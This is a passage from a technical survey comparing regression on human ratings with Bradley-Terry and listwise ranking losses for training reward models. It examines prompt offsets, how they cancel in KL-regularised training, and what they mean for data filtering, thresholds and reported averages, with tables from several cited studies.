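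The test's labels can also favor one model. A released Skywork model beat the best model of Wang and colleagues by 11 to 19 percentage points on the hard chat questions where GPT-4 had picked the correct response, but by at most 2.2 points where people had picked it. Skywork's training data included GPT-4's judgments, which may explain the difference. Both models learned from comparisons, so the ranking loss can't explain it.

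A fair test keeps the prompts, responses and base model fixed, and changes only the loss and the kind of label it needs.

### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

Wang and colleagues created HelpSteer2-Preference to compare the two objectives on the same data, and they describe their experiment as the first matched comparison. Three to five annotators both rated and compared each pair of responses. For each pair, the researchers averaged the three most similar preferences. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which even these three differed widely, along with pairs whose average rounded to zero. This left 6,766 pairs for training.

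All the models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and their training was closely but not exactly matched. The regression models trained twice on the ratings of about 20,000 responses, while the ranking-trained models trained once on about 13,500 responses because a second pass made them overfit. The regression models therefore processed about three times as much text.

Besides the plain Bradley-Terry loss, Wang and colleagues tried two versions that use the strength of the preference, m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

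margin loss = −ln sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

scaled loss = −m × ln sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The margin loss, which Meta used for Llama 2, requires a wider gap between the two responses' scores when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss, which Wang and colleagues introduced, has the same effect as repeating a "much better" pair three times in the training data. The table gives some values from their paper.

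| Chosen score minus rejected score | Human preference | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Much better | 0.049 | 0.693 | 0.146 |
| 1 | Slightly better | 0.313 | 0.693 | 0.313 |
| 1 | Much better | 0.313 | 2.127 | 0.940 |
| −1 | Slightly better | 1.313 | 2.127 | 1.313 |
| −3 | Much better | 3.049 | 6.002 | 9.146 |

In the third row, the model ranks the pair correctly, but the margin loss is as high as for the wrongly ordered pair in the fourth row. Wang and colleagues suggest that such a high loss could push the model away from correct predictions. This is doubtful, because the margin loss still pushes the model to widen the gap in the right direction, and the scaled loss pushes almost as hard (the derivatives are 0.88 for the margin loss and 0.81 for the scaled loss). The two losses differ more on serious mistakes, such as the one in the last row, where the scaled loss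 pushes nearly three times as hard as the margin loss.

Only the margin loss also reliably turns stronger preferences into larger gaps between scores. Suppose 90% of labels favor one kind of response over another. The plain loss is lowest at a gap of 2.20. So is the scaled loss, whether the preferences are all slight or all strong, because multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't move its minimum. The margin loss is lowest at a gap of 3.10 if the preferences are slight and 5.08 if they are strong.

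The scaled loss instead weights preferences by their strength when labels conflict. If annotators slightly prefer the first kind of response in six of ten similar pairs and strongly prefer the second kind in the other four, a model trained with the plain loss scores the first kind 0.41 higher. With the scaled loss, the weights total 6 for the first kind and 12 for the second, so the model scores the second kind 0.69 higher.

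### What the matched comparison found

RewardBench contains 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The overall score is the average accuracy over four categories, three of which appear in the table. The models scored almost the same on the fourth, which consists of easier chat questions.

| Training | Overall | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
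| Regression, all five attributes | 92.4 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Plain, started from the helpfulness regression model | 92.7 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Margin, started from the same model | 93.0 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Scaled, started from the same model | 93.7 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
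| The same, after extrapolation | 94.1 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

Regression on helpfulness scored 1.5 points higher than the plain ranking loss on a test of ranking. The ranking model was better at reasoning, where one response is correct and the other is wrong, but worse on safety and hard chat questions. With the scaled loss, the ranking model nearly matched the regression model. Wang and colleagues conclude that the form of the labels and the loss matter little, as long as the loss uses all the information that annotators gave.

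The smallest differences in the table mean very little. If two models disagree about which response is better on 5% of the pairs, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 0.4 points, so the 0.3-point gap between regression and the scaled loss is no evidence that either is better.

The researchers also used RewardBench to choose among saved versions of each model and to set the weights of the five attributes, so all the scores are somewhat inflated. They later found 42 training prompts that shared a run of seven words with a RewardBench prompt. When they retrained the model that had scored 93.7 without these prompts, it scored 93.3.

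Starting the ranking model from the regression model uses both kinds of label. The regression model already gives sensible scores between 0 and 4, which the ranking loss then refines, whereas a new output layer would start with arbitrary scores. Only the scaled loss improved on the regression model's score of 93.0. Extrapolation moves the network's parameters further in the direction they changed between the regression model and the final ranking model. Wang and colleagues tried nearly thirty step sizes and kept the best, so some of the final 0.4-point gain may be luck.

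In the reverse order, a regression model that started from the scaled ranking model scored 92.2, below the 93.0 of a regression model trained directly. The ranking model's scores can be as low as −35, so regression on a scale from 0 to 4 begins with very large errors.

Another experiment separates the effect of the loss from that of the labels. The researchers converted the helpfulness ratings into pairs, again started from the regression model, and trained with the scaled loss. This model scored 92.9, no better than regression alone, while the one trained on real preferences scored 93.7. The improvement seems to come from the information people added when they compared the responses, not from the ranking loss itself.

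The labels also mattered more than the loss when Wang and colleagues trained language models on the comparisons without a reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the plain, margin and scaled losses gave win rates of 40.4%, 41.1% and 41.0%. With the plain loss, replacing the real preferences with ratings converted to preferences lowered the win rate to 32.6%.

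Filtering the labels affected the score about as much as changing the loss. Keeping the pairs on which annotators differed widely lowered the best unextrapolated model's score from 93.7 to 92.7, and averaging all the annotators' preferences instead of the three most similar lowered it further, to 92.3.

These RewardBench scores don't measure agreement with human ratings, because the benchmark tests only ranking within a prompt. The best ranking model's scores for the benchmark's responses ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response with a score of −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse one in its pair. The regression model's scores mostly stayed between 0 and 4. Wang and colleagues therefore call them well calibrated, but a model can stay within the scale and still give a 3 to responses that people would rate 1.

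RewardBench 2 replaced RewardBench in 2025. Most of its prompts have one good response and three bad ones, which reduces the score for random guessing from 50% to 25%. Like the original, it compares responses only within a prompt.

### Predicting winners one response at a time

A model can also learn from preferences without ever looking at two responses together. Sun and colleagues label each response that won its comparison 1 and each that lost 0, then train an ordinary classifier to predict the label of a single response. The classifier's log-odds of winning serve as the score. For one pair, the loss is

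−ln sigmoid(r_winner) − ln sigmoid(−r_loser).

Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, the classifier's loss changes when the same constant is added to all of a prompt's scores. It is 0.95 when the winner and loser score 0.5 and −0.5, 1.06 when they score 1.2 and 0.2, and 4.22 when they score 5.2 and 4.2. The Bradley-Terry loss is 0.313 in all three cases. Every prompt contributes as many winners as losers, so the classifier learns to centre each prompt's scores near zero. It does not learn absolute quality, because a poor response that beat a terrible one is labelled 1, while a good response that lost to an excellent one is labelled 0.

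Sun and colleagues compared the two losses in more than 12,000 training runs, using responses from six language models to prompts from two Anthropic datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. The reward models were small networks that took a fixed numerical representation of the text as input. For the classifier they also tried decision trees, which the Bradley-Terry loss can't easily train. An existing reward model labeled the training data in place of annotators. To test each trained model, they used it to pick the best of 500 responses to a prompt, and counted a higher score from the existing reward model as success.

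The classifiers generally chose better responses than the models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. They did so at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons, and their choices worsened less as the labels got noisier. The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Sun and colleagues tested error rates from 5% to 38%, a range they consider realistic for people.

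Surprisingly, the classifier often won even though the simulated labels exactly followed the assumption behind the Bradley-Terry loss. The simulated annotators chose the better response with probability sigmoid(β × true gap), where β controls the noise, and this is the Bradley-Terry formula with rescaled rewards. When data are limited and noisy, a reward model trained with a loss that correctly describes how annotators choose is not necessarily the best at selecting responses.

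Both methods learned from preferences, so the experiment doesn't compare either with training on ratings. The networks were also small, and large models may behave differently when all their parameters are trained.

Reward models also selected better responses when the simulated annotators had compared responses to different prompts rather than to the same prompt. The advantage was greatest when the two responses to a prompt were similar in quality. Sun and colleagues created such pairs by taking the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, and models trained on them often learned almost nothing useful. When the pairs were the best and worst of ten, comparisons within a prompt worked about as well as comparisons across prompts. Two randomly chosen responses were nearly as similar in quality as the middle-ranked ones, so ordinary preference datasets may often contain pairs from which a model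 learns little.

### A listwise loss and an easy test

*Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards* (Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) compares ListNet, a ranking loss that uses a whole list of responses at once, with squared error and several other losses. The task was to score explanations of how two sentences are related, for example why "A man is playing guitar on stage" implies "A musician is performing". Every pair of sentences came with five explanations, each with a target score.

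ListNet turns the target scores y for a list into shares that add up to 1, by dividing each e^y by the sum over the list. It does the same with the model's scores, f, and compares the two sets of shares:

loss = −Σ share_i(y) × ln share_i(f).

Adding a constant to all the model's scores doesn't change the ListNet loss, as with the Bradley-Terry loss. But the ListNet loss is lowest when the gap between any two of the model's scores equals the gap between their target scores. The model therefore learns distances as well as order, which requires ratings.

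The reported differences are large. With RoBERTa, a language model of 125 million parameters, the results were:

| Loss | Spearman correlation with target scores | Spread of predictions divided by spread of targets |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.512 | 0.089 |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.547 | 0.124 |
| RankNet | 0.682 | 0.341 |
| ListNet | 0.920 | 0.920 |

RankNet applies the Bradley-Terry loss to every pair in a list. Bailleux and colleagues argue that squared error compresses scores and that ranking losses avoid this. In one example, the regression model scored five explanations between 0.48 and 0.51, and the ListNet model scored them between 0.13 and 0.91.

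These data make the task very easy, however, because only the best of the five explanations was written by a person. The other four are fixed templates. One is nonsense about penguin migration and umbrellas, and the "fair" one just states that the premise supports the hypothesis. A model can identify the quality level of these four from their wording, without judging the explanation, and can recognize the best one because it doesn't match a template.

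Each target score is drawn at random from a range for its level, with small adjustments. The ranges overlap, so a "poor" explanation sometimes gets a higher target than a "fair" one. If we ignore the adjustments, a program that recognised the templates and returned each level's average score would have a Pearson correlation of about 0.93 with the targets. This is very close to ListNet's result, which suggests that ListNet learned to recognise the templates and had little else to learn. Four larger models trained with ListNet all had a Spearman correlation of 1.000. Bailleux and colleagues describe a version of the data without overlapping ranges as too easy.

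On such a task, squared error should also do well, so its poor result needs another explanation. Regression shrinks predictions towards the average when a model is uncertain, but only to a limited extent. Squared error is lowest when the spread of the predictions, divided by the spread of the targets, equals their correlation. With a correlation of about 0.5, the predictions should have had about half the spread of the targets, but they had only 9%. Stretching them nearly sixfold around their average would have reduced the squared error. The regression model had therefore failed to minimise its loss, perhaps because of the training settings. The models that Stahl and colleagues trained on human ratings of story feedback did not have this problem.

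The reported numbers also contain inconsistencies. With squared error and with RankNet, RoBERTa's results match those of a different model, DeBERTa, to three decimals. For RoBERTa with ListNet, the paper reports Spearman correlations of both 0.920 and 0.751. The study is weak evidence that ranking losses beat regression, and because the order of the explanations was fixed by design, it provides little evidence about agreement with people.

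### Learning from ratings or from their differences

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, use mathematics to ask when pairing helps. They assume that numerical ratings are available and compare two ways of using them. Value regression uses the regression loss. Value difference regression takes two responses to the same prompt and minimises

[(r₁ − r₂) − (h₁ − h₂)]²,

where r₁ and r₂ are the model's scores and h₁ and h₂ the ratings. For ratings of 4 and 2, scores of 3.5 and 2.5 give a loss of 1, and so do scores of 1.2 and 0.2. Averaged over all pairs, this loss is proportional to the within-prompt error, so it ignores prompt offsets, as the Bradley-Terry loss does.

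But the difference loss uses the sizes of the rating differences, while the Bradley-Terry loss uses only which response won. Scores of 7 and −1 have a difference loss of 36, because the scores differ by 8 and the ratings by 2, but a Bradley-Terry loss of only 0.0003. Lee and colleagues leave the Bradley-Terry loss for future work, so their theorems apply to it only by analogy.

Their central assumption is that the true reward has two parts:

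reward(x, y) = f(x, y) + b(x).

The model can learn f, which depends on the prompt x and the response y. The prompt term b is the same for all responses to a prompt and may be too complicated for the model to represent. For example, people might generally rate answers about cooking higher than answers about tax.

The prompt term can mislead value regression. Suppose a model scores responses using a straight-line function of length. Two responses to one prompt are 100 and 200 words long, with ratings of 2 and 1. Two responses to another prompt are 500 and 600 words long, with ratings of 5 and 4. Within each prompt, the longer response is rated one point lower. But the line that best fits all four ratings rises by 0.65 points per hundred words, because the prompt with longer responses has higher ratings. Value regression therefore puts both pairs in the wrong order. Value difference regression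 compares responses only within prompts, so it learns the correct slope of −1 point per hundred words.

### What the bounds imply

Lee and colleagues measure error after subtracting each prompt's average from both the scores and the true rewards. This is the right measure for choosing among responses to one prompt, but it leaves out how accurately value regression predicts the prompt averages.

Their first result applies when the model is chosen from a finite list of candidate functions. Let P be the number of prompts, N the total number of ratings and σ² the variance of the rating noise. F is the largest score any candidate can give, R is the largest possible reward, and ε is the smallest mean squared error that any candidate could achieve on the full reward, including the prompt term. Leaving out constants and a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, the error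 is, with high probability, at most

value regression: 2ε + (F² + FR)/P + σ²/N

value difference regression: F²/P + (σ² + FR)/N.

If no candidate can represent the prompt term, ε stays in the first bound no matter how much data there is. Taking differences removes ε and divides FR by the number of ratings instead of the number of prompts, which makes that term eight times smaller when each prompt has eight responses. Lee and colleagues construct a case in which value regression keeps choosing worse responses as the number of prompts grows, while value difference regression almost always chooses the best ones.

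The second result is less favorable to differences. It covers linear models, which score a response by a weighted sum of d features. If the model can represent the whole reward, the bounds, again without constants and logarithms, are

value regression: σ²d/N + R²α²d/N²

value difference regression: σ²d_c/N + R²α_c²d_c/N².

d_c counts the independent directions in which responses to the same prompt differ, so it is never larger than d. α and α_c are large when the data contain little information about some direction that matters, where α describes single responses and α_c describes differences. Either can be much larger than the other. If the model can't represent the prompt term, the bound for value regression gains ε and several related terms, but the bound for differences stays the same.

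One of their examples shows why training on differences can do worse. Each response has a single feature, which is usually 1 and occasionally 2, and the reward is the feature times an unknown weight. Every rated response gives information about the weight. For example, a rating of 3 for a response with feature 1 suggests a weight of 3. A pair gives information only if its two features differ. If 1% of responses have feature 2, only about 2% of pairs differ, and α_c² is 50.5 while α² is 3.9. The advantage of value regression depends on there being no prompt term, because otherwise a rating of 3 could reflect an easy prompt.

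These are upper limits on the error, and a smaller limit for one method doesn't prove that it does better. Lee and colleagues therefore ran simulations with 200 prompts and eight rated responses for each. The possible responses fell into two groups that differed in quality, and most of the rated responses for a prompt came from one group. Each method then picked the response it scored highest. The table shows the quality lost by value regression minus the quality lost by value difference regression, so negative numbers mean that value regression did better. The size of the prompt term is relative to the typical size of f.

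| Share of ratings from the less common group | No prompt term | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.839 | −0.833 | −0.815 | −0.747 | −0.569 |
| 2% | −0.004 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.081 | 0.249 |
| 10% | −0.001 | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.059 | 0.198 |
| 50% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Without a prompt term, value regression did better in every simulated problem, but only slightly unless one group was missing entirely. A prompt term a quarter the size of f was enough to cancel this lead at 2%, and with larger ones value difference regression did substantially better. In this simulation, wrongly ignoring the prompt term was much worse than wrongly allowing for it, provided each prompt had at least a few informative comparisons.

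### Tests on language-model responses

Lee and colleagues also tested both methods on real text. They collected 1,000 prompts, used a small Llama model to generate 1,000 responses to each, and rated the responses with three existing reward models. They then trained linear models on 800 of the prompts to predict these ratings from the Llama model's internal representation of each response, and used the linear models to choose responses to the other 200.

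With 64 or more rated responses per training prompt, value difference regression chose better responses than value regression for all three sources of ratings. At 512 per prompt, it reduced the lost quality by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. Two of the sources were Skywork models that learned from comparisons, so arbitrary prompt offsets in their scores could have made value regression do worse. These offsets can't fully explain the difference, because the largest reduction came with ArmoRM, which learned from absolute ratings.

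Human datasets have far fewer responses per prompt. HelpSteer2 has two and HelpSteer about four, and nobody collects 64 human ratings for every prompt in a training set of this kind. A linear model on fixed features is also less able to represent a prompt term than a large language model that adjusts all its parameters. Both differences limit what the experiment implies for ordinary reward models.

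In a final experiment, Lee and colleagues replaced the difference loss with a Bradley-Terry loss and used the models to guide a search for solutions to competition mathematics problems. The labels were estimates of how likely each reasoning step was to lead to a correct answer. With linear models, the search solved 16 of 100 problems using the Bradley-Terry loss and 15 using value regression. With small neural networks, it solved 13 and 10, respectively. These differences are too small to favor either loss.

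The theory may help explain why plain ranking had no advantage in the HelpSteer2 experiment. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that HelpSteer2's average helpfulness rating hardly differs between prompts, so ignoring prompt offsets makes little difference there. Pairing could help more on HelpSteer, where prompts do differ, if a model can't predict those differences from the prompt. The assumption that a prompt shifts the ratings of all its responses by the same amount may also fail. If annotators use the full scale for factual questions but only 2 to 4 for poems, the prompt changes the distances between ratings as well as their average, and subtracting one rating from another doesn't remove that effect.

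## Which uses of the score does the difference affect?

The scores of ranking-trained and rating-trained models differ mainly in their prompt offsets, which the regression loss constrains and the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't. A wrong offset does harm only when someone compares scores across prompts. The table, which extends a list by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, sorts the common uses of a reward model by whether they involve such comparisons.

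| Use of the scores | Effect of adding a constant to all scores for one prompt |
|---|---|
| Choosing the best of several responses to one prompt | None |
| Training a language model with a penalty for moving away from its starting point | None on the ideal result |
| Comparing two systems that answered the same prompts | None, because the constant cancels in the difference |
| Keeping the highest-scoring share of a dataset with many prompts | Changes which responses are kept |
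| Accepting every response above a fixed score | Changes how many responses are accepted and how good they are |
| Reporting a system's average quality | Shifts the average |

### Why offsets cancel in training

The penalty in reinforcement learning is the weight β multiplied by the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. For a prompt x, let π_ref(y|x) be the starting model's probability of writing response y, and π(y|x) the trained model's. Training maximises the average score minus the penalty,

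Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y|x) ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where both sums run over all possible responses. Now define a third set of probabilities,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(x, y) = β ln[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x). If we substitute this into the objective, the π_ref terms cancel and leave

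β ln Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves this identity in a more general form. The first term doesn't depend on the trained model. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same, so the best possible trained model is π*.

Adding an offset c(x) to the score r(x, y) multiplies both π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) and Z(x) by e^(c(x)/β), so π* stays the same. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) states this result as a lemma. Suppose three responses start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and have scores of 1, 2 and 0, with β = 1. Multiplying each probability by e^(score) gives weights of 1.36, 2.22 and 0.20, and dividing by their sum gives final probabilities of 36%, 59% and 5%. Adding 4 to every score changes the weights to 74.2, 121.0 and 10.9 but does not change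 the final probabilities.

A real network may be unable to reach π* on every prompt at once, but the offset still doesn't change which network is best. The trained model's probabilities add up to 1, so the offset raises the average score for a prompt by exactly c(x), whatever the model writes. The offset therefore adds the same constant to the objective for every network.

In practice, training uses only a few sampled responses, so an offset can add noise. Each update makes a sampled response more likely in proportion to its score. An offset of +4 gives every response sampled for that prompt an extra push. These pushes cancel on average, but not in a small sample. Training algorithms therefore subtract a baseline from the scores. *MMR1* (2025) shows that any baseline that depends only on the prompt leaves the average update unchanged.

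*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the two best-known algorithms get their baselines. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) usually trains an extra output of the network to predict the score, so it has to learn the offsets before it can remove them. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation, so scores of 5, 6 and 7 produce the same updates as scores of 1, 2 and 3.

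### Selecting data across many prompts

Filtering a dataset is different because it compares responses to different prompts. In the earlier three-prompt example, the model ordered the responses to each prompt perfectly but had offsets of 4, 0 and −4. Keeping the three highest-scoring responses out of nine would select all three responses to the first prompt, which have human ratings of 1, 2 and 3. Their average is 2, while a random choice would average 3 and the best choice 4.33.

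Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's Poolwise protocol measures this kind of selection on real data. It takes a pool of N responses to many prompts, keeps the K with the highest scores and averages their human ratings:

selected quality = (1/K) × (sum of the human ratings of the kept responses).

In the main tests, K is 30% of N. The protocol reports pairwise accuracy within prompts separately, so that readers don't overlook poor selection because a model ranks well, or attribute good selection to its ranking skill.

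The regression loss splits into a within-prompt error and the squared gap between a prompt's mean score and its mean rating. To find out whether training can improve selection, they trained three versions of a model that differed only in the second part. One version learned to match each prompt's own mean rating, another learned to match the mean rating of a different prompt chosen at random, and the third omitted this part from its loss. The third version is equivalent to the value difference regression that Lee and colleagues analysed.

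The models were Qwen3 language models with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. They were trained on four rated responses to each of 5,239 HelpSteer prompts and tested on 1,123 other prompts. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Mean rating used in training | Rating of kept responses (1.7B) | Pairwise accuracy (1.7B) | Rating of kept responses (0.6B) | Pairwise accuracy (0.6B) |
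|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt's own | 3.345 | 75.3% | 3.297 | 73.4% |
| Another prompt's | 3.234 | 74.7% | 3.175 | 73.7% |
| None | 3.226 | 76.1% | 3.202 | 74.2% |

At 1.7 billion parameters, training on the correct means raised the rating of the kept responses by 0.118 points compared with training without means (95% interval 0.072 to 0.160). The difference was positive in all five runs. Random selection would have given a rating of 2.850, and a perfect sort by the human ratings would have given 3.808. The version trained on the correct means achieved 52% of that possible gain, compared with 39% for the version trained without means. The version trained on the wrong means did no better than the one trained without means, so the benefit comes from the information in the means, not from the extra loss term.

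The version without means had the highest pairwise accuracy at both sizes but still selected worse data, so a developer who chose a model by that measure would have chosen the wrong one for data selection. The ranking result also fits Lee and colleagues' theory, under which training on differences could help on HelpSteer.

### How much of the gap comes from the loss?

A second set of models learned from 6,667 pairs of HelpSteer2 responses and selected from 378 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each. This set included models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. The figures for the 1.7-billion-parameter models were:

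| Training | Rating of kept responses | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, each pair's own mean | 3.222 | 68.1% |
| Regression, another pair's mean | 3.144 | 66.4% |
| Regression, no mean | 3.162 | 65.0% |
| Bradley-Terry | 3.042 | 66.8% |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin from the ratings | 3.072 | 66.8% |

The model trained with ordinary regression beat the one trained with the Bradley-Terry loss by 0.180 points, with an interval from 0.124 to 0.244. Little of this lead comes from better ranking. When the two models chose the best of four responses to each prompt, the regression model led by only 0.016 points, and the interval included zero.

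The missing mean ratings don't explain the whole difference either. Regression without means ignores prompt offsets, as the Bradley-Terry loss does, but it still selected responses rated 0.120 points higher than the Bradley-Terry model's. Only the remaining 0.060 points come from the means. The 0.120 points may come from learning the size of each difference between ratings, although the margin version also used that information and gained only 0.030. Training settings may also contribute, since the regression models shared one set and the Bradley-Terry model had its own.

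Mean ratings help on HelpSteer2 even though human ratings hardly differ between prompts. With only two responses per prompt, the average still varies because some pairs happen to contain two good responses and others two bad ones. Only the mean rating shows which kind of pair it is.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski lost the weights of the two 1.7-billion-parameter control models used in these HelpSteer2 comparisons after scoring the responses. Replacement models trained with the same settings put the three regression versions in the same order, but agreed with the originals on only 81% to 85% of response pairs. The HelpSteer experiment with four responses per prompt doesn't have this problem.

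### Removing the offsets makes selection worse

If ranking-trained models' offsets were arbitrary, removing them should improve selection, or at least not worsen it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on six released reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each of the 378 HelpSteer prompts, two small language models wrote twelve extra responses. They subtracted the average score of these twelve from the scores of the prompt's four rated responses, then selected the top 30% again. The subtraction doesn't change the order of responses within a prompt.

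Selection got worse for all six models:

| Reward model | Labels it learned from | Rating of kept responses before | Change | Share of kept responses replaced | Rating of those added | Rating of those removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | Comparisons | 3.27 | −0.33 | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 |
| Skywork v0.2 (Llama 3.1) | Comparisons | 3.24 | −0.26 | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 |
| Tulu 3 | Comparisons | 3.20 | −0.15 | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 |
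| ArmoRM | Ratings | 3.33 | −0.13 | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| URM | Ratings | 3.28 | −0.15 | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 |
| DPA | Ratings | 3.31 | −0.07 | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 |

The change equals the share replaced times the difference between the last two columns. For the first model, the change is 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33. Random selection would have averaged 2.83, so this model lost three quarters of its advantage over random selection.

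Removing the prompt averages lowered the rating of kept responses by an average of 0.25 points for the ranking-trained models and 0.11 for the rating-trained ones. We'd expect the opposite if training on comparisons produced meaningless offsets. On this dataset, the features that a network learns from comparisons seem mostly to shift all of a prompt's scores in the right direction. The result for the model trained on HelpSteer2 without mean ratings supports this explanation, because it lost 0.16 points even though it never had a target for its averages. The model trained on the wrong means, which corrupted its offsets, lost only 0.07.

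The rating-trained models still selected slightly better data before the subtraction, with an average of 3.31 against 3.24. ArmoRM and DPA had HelpSteer ratings in their training data, which may explain their small lead.

The result also holds on other datasets and without human raters. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski repeated the test on IFEval, where a program checks whether each response follows instructions such as a word limit. Removing the offsets lowered the pass rate of kept responses by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models. On a set of news summaries scored by how much of the important content they contain, selection got worse for five of the six models, though one of those five losses could be due to chance. Two LLM judges also lost points on HelpSteer, 0.10 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.22 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

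The offsets may be informative but still inaccurate. To see how much better they could be, the researchers kept each model's order within every prompt and used the human ratings to choose the best number of responses to keep from each prompt. This would have raised the rating of the kept responses by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the order as well would have added only 0.04 to 0.06 points. These figures somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because an allocation based on the human ratings can avoid prompts where the model's order is wrong and benefit from noise in the ratings, which no model could predict. Even so, most of the possible improvement in filtering seems to come from comparing prompts more accurately.

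### What a higher average rating is worth

Selecting responses by raw score yields better-rated data partly because it favors prompts that are easy to answer well. Removing the offsets shifted 29 to 102 of the 454 kept responses away from the third of prompts with the best-rated responses. Someone building a training set may not want to lose the hard prompts. Keeping the best response to every prompt retains them and makes the offsets irrelevant.

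It's also unclear whether better selection leads to better language models. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one 1.7-billion-parameter model on data selected with raw scores and another on data selected after removing the offsets. LLM judges preferred neither model, but each won only 50% to 51% of comparisons with the model it started from. Training therefore had hardly any visible effect, and the test couldn't have detected a difference between the two datasets.

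### Thresholds and reported averages

Reward models' scores vary much more between prompts than human ratings do. On HelpSteer2, differences between prompts account for 34% to 64% of the variance in the six models' scores but almost none of the variance in human ratings. On HelpSteer, they account for 45% to 65% of the variance in scores from eighteen released scorers, including some LLM judges, and 26% of the variance in human ratings.

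Rater noise could explain part of the gap on HelpSteer. Noise varies from response to response, so it inflates the variance within prompts and hides real differences between prompts. Correcting for it raises the human figure to between 32% and 55%, depending on how reliable the raters were. The top of that range matches the figures for many of the models. No such correction closes the gap on HelpSteer2.

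We can't tell from the size of this share which model selects well, because stretching all scores with an increasing function changes the share but not the selection. Selecting well depends on whether the prompts with high average scores are the ones with good responses, and that seems to depend on the model reading the prompt. When the researchers replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, a large part of the variance still lay between prompts, but the correlation between the models' averages and people's averages fell to nearly zero.

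A fixed threshold requires a given score to mean the same thing on new data, so ordering the responses well within one dataset is not enough. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the HelpSteer prompts into halves and set each model's threshold to keep 30% of the responses in one half. They then applied that threshold to the other half and to HelpSteer2. Each cell below gives the results from setting the threshold on each half.

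| Reward model | Labels | Share kept, other half of HelpSteer | Share kept, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 | Comparisons | 26%, 33% | 46%, 49% |
| Skywork v0.2 | Comparisons | 30%, 30% | 33%, 32% |
| Tulu 3 | Comparisons | 30%, 31% | 49%, 50% |
| ArmoRM | Ratings | 26%, 35% | 54%, 57% |
| URM | Ratings | 27%, 32% | 58%, 60% |
| DPA | Ratings | 29%, 34% | 54%, 57% |

The thresholds worked acceptably on new prompts from the same source, but on HelpSteer2 five of the six models kept about 1.5 to 2 times as many responses as intended. The three models trained on ratings missed the intended number by the most.

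Some of the increase may be correct. The two datasets differ in their responses, raters and rating procedure, so HelpSteer2 may contain more responses that deserve to pass. The average rating of the accepted responses supports this, because it stayed between 3.19 and 3.39, close to its level on HelpSteer. But the share of accepted responses rated below 2 rose from at most 3% to between 3% and 9%. A threshold set on one dataset can therefore give roughly the expected average quality on another, while accepting a larger share of bad responses and a very different number of responses overall.

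Average scores have a similar problem when systems answer different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried 20 ways of assigning different mixes of prompts to five language models, and ranked the models by average score each time. The ranking differed from the ranking on the full set of prompts in 0 to 12 of the 20 cases, depending on the reward model. Subtracting offsets did not clearly improve the results.

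Prompt length is one likely cause of misleading changes in average reward. All seventeen reward models tested scored responses to the longer half of the HelpSteer2 prompts lower on average, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, while people's ratings hardly differed between the two halves. A company that tracks its chatbot by average reward could therefore see an apparent drop in quality just because users started writing longer prompts.

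### Which measures predicted the quality of the trained model

Since offsets cancel in training, how well a reward model ranks responses to the same prompt should predict how good it is for training. Two studies from 2024 tested this and found only partial support.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model nine times, each time with a different reward model. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each training pair consisted of the highest-scoring response and another one. Users of Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes comparing the trained models, without knowing which was which.

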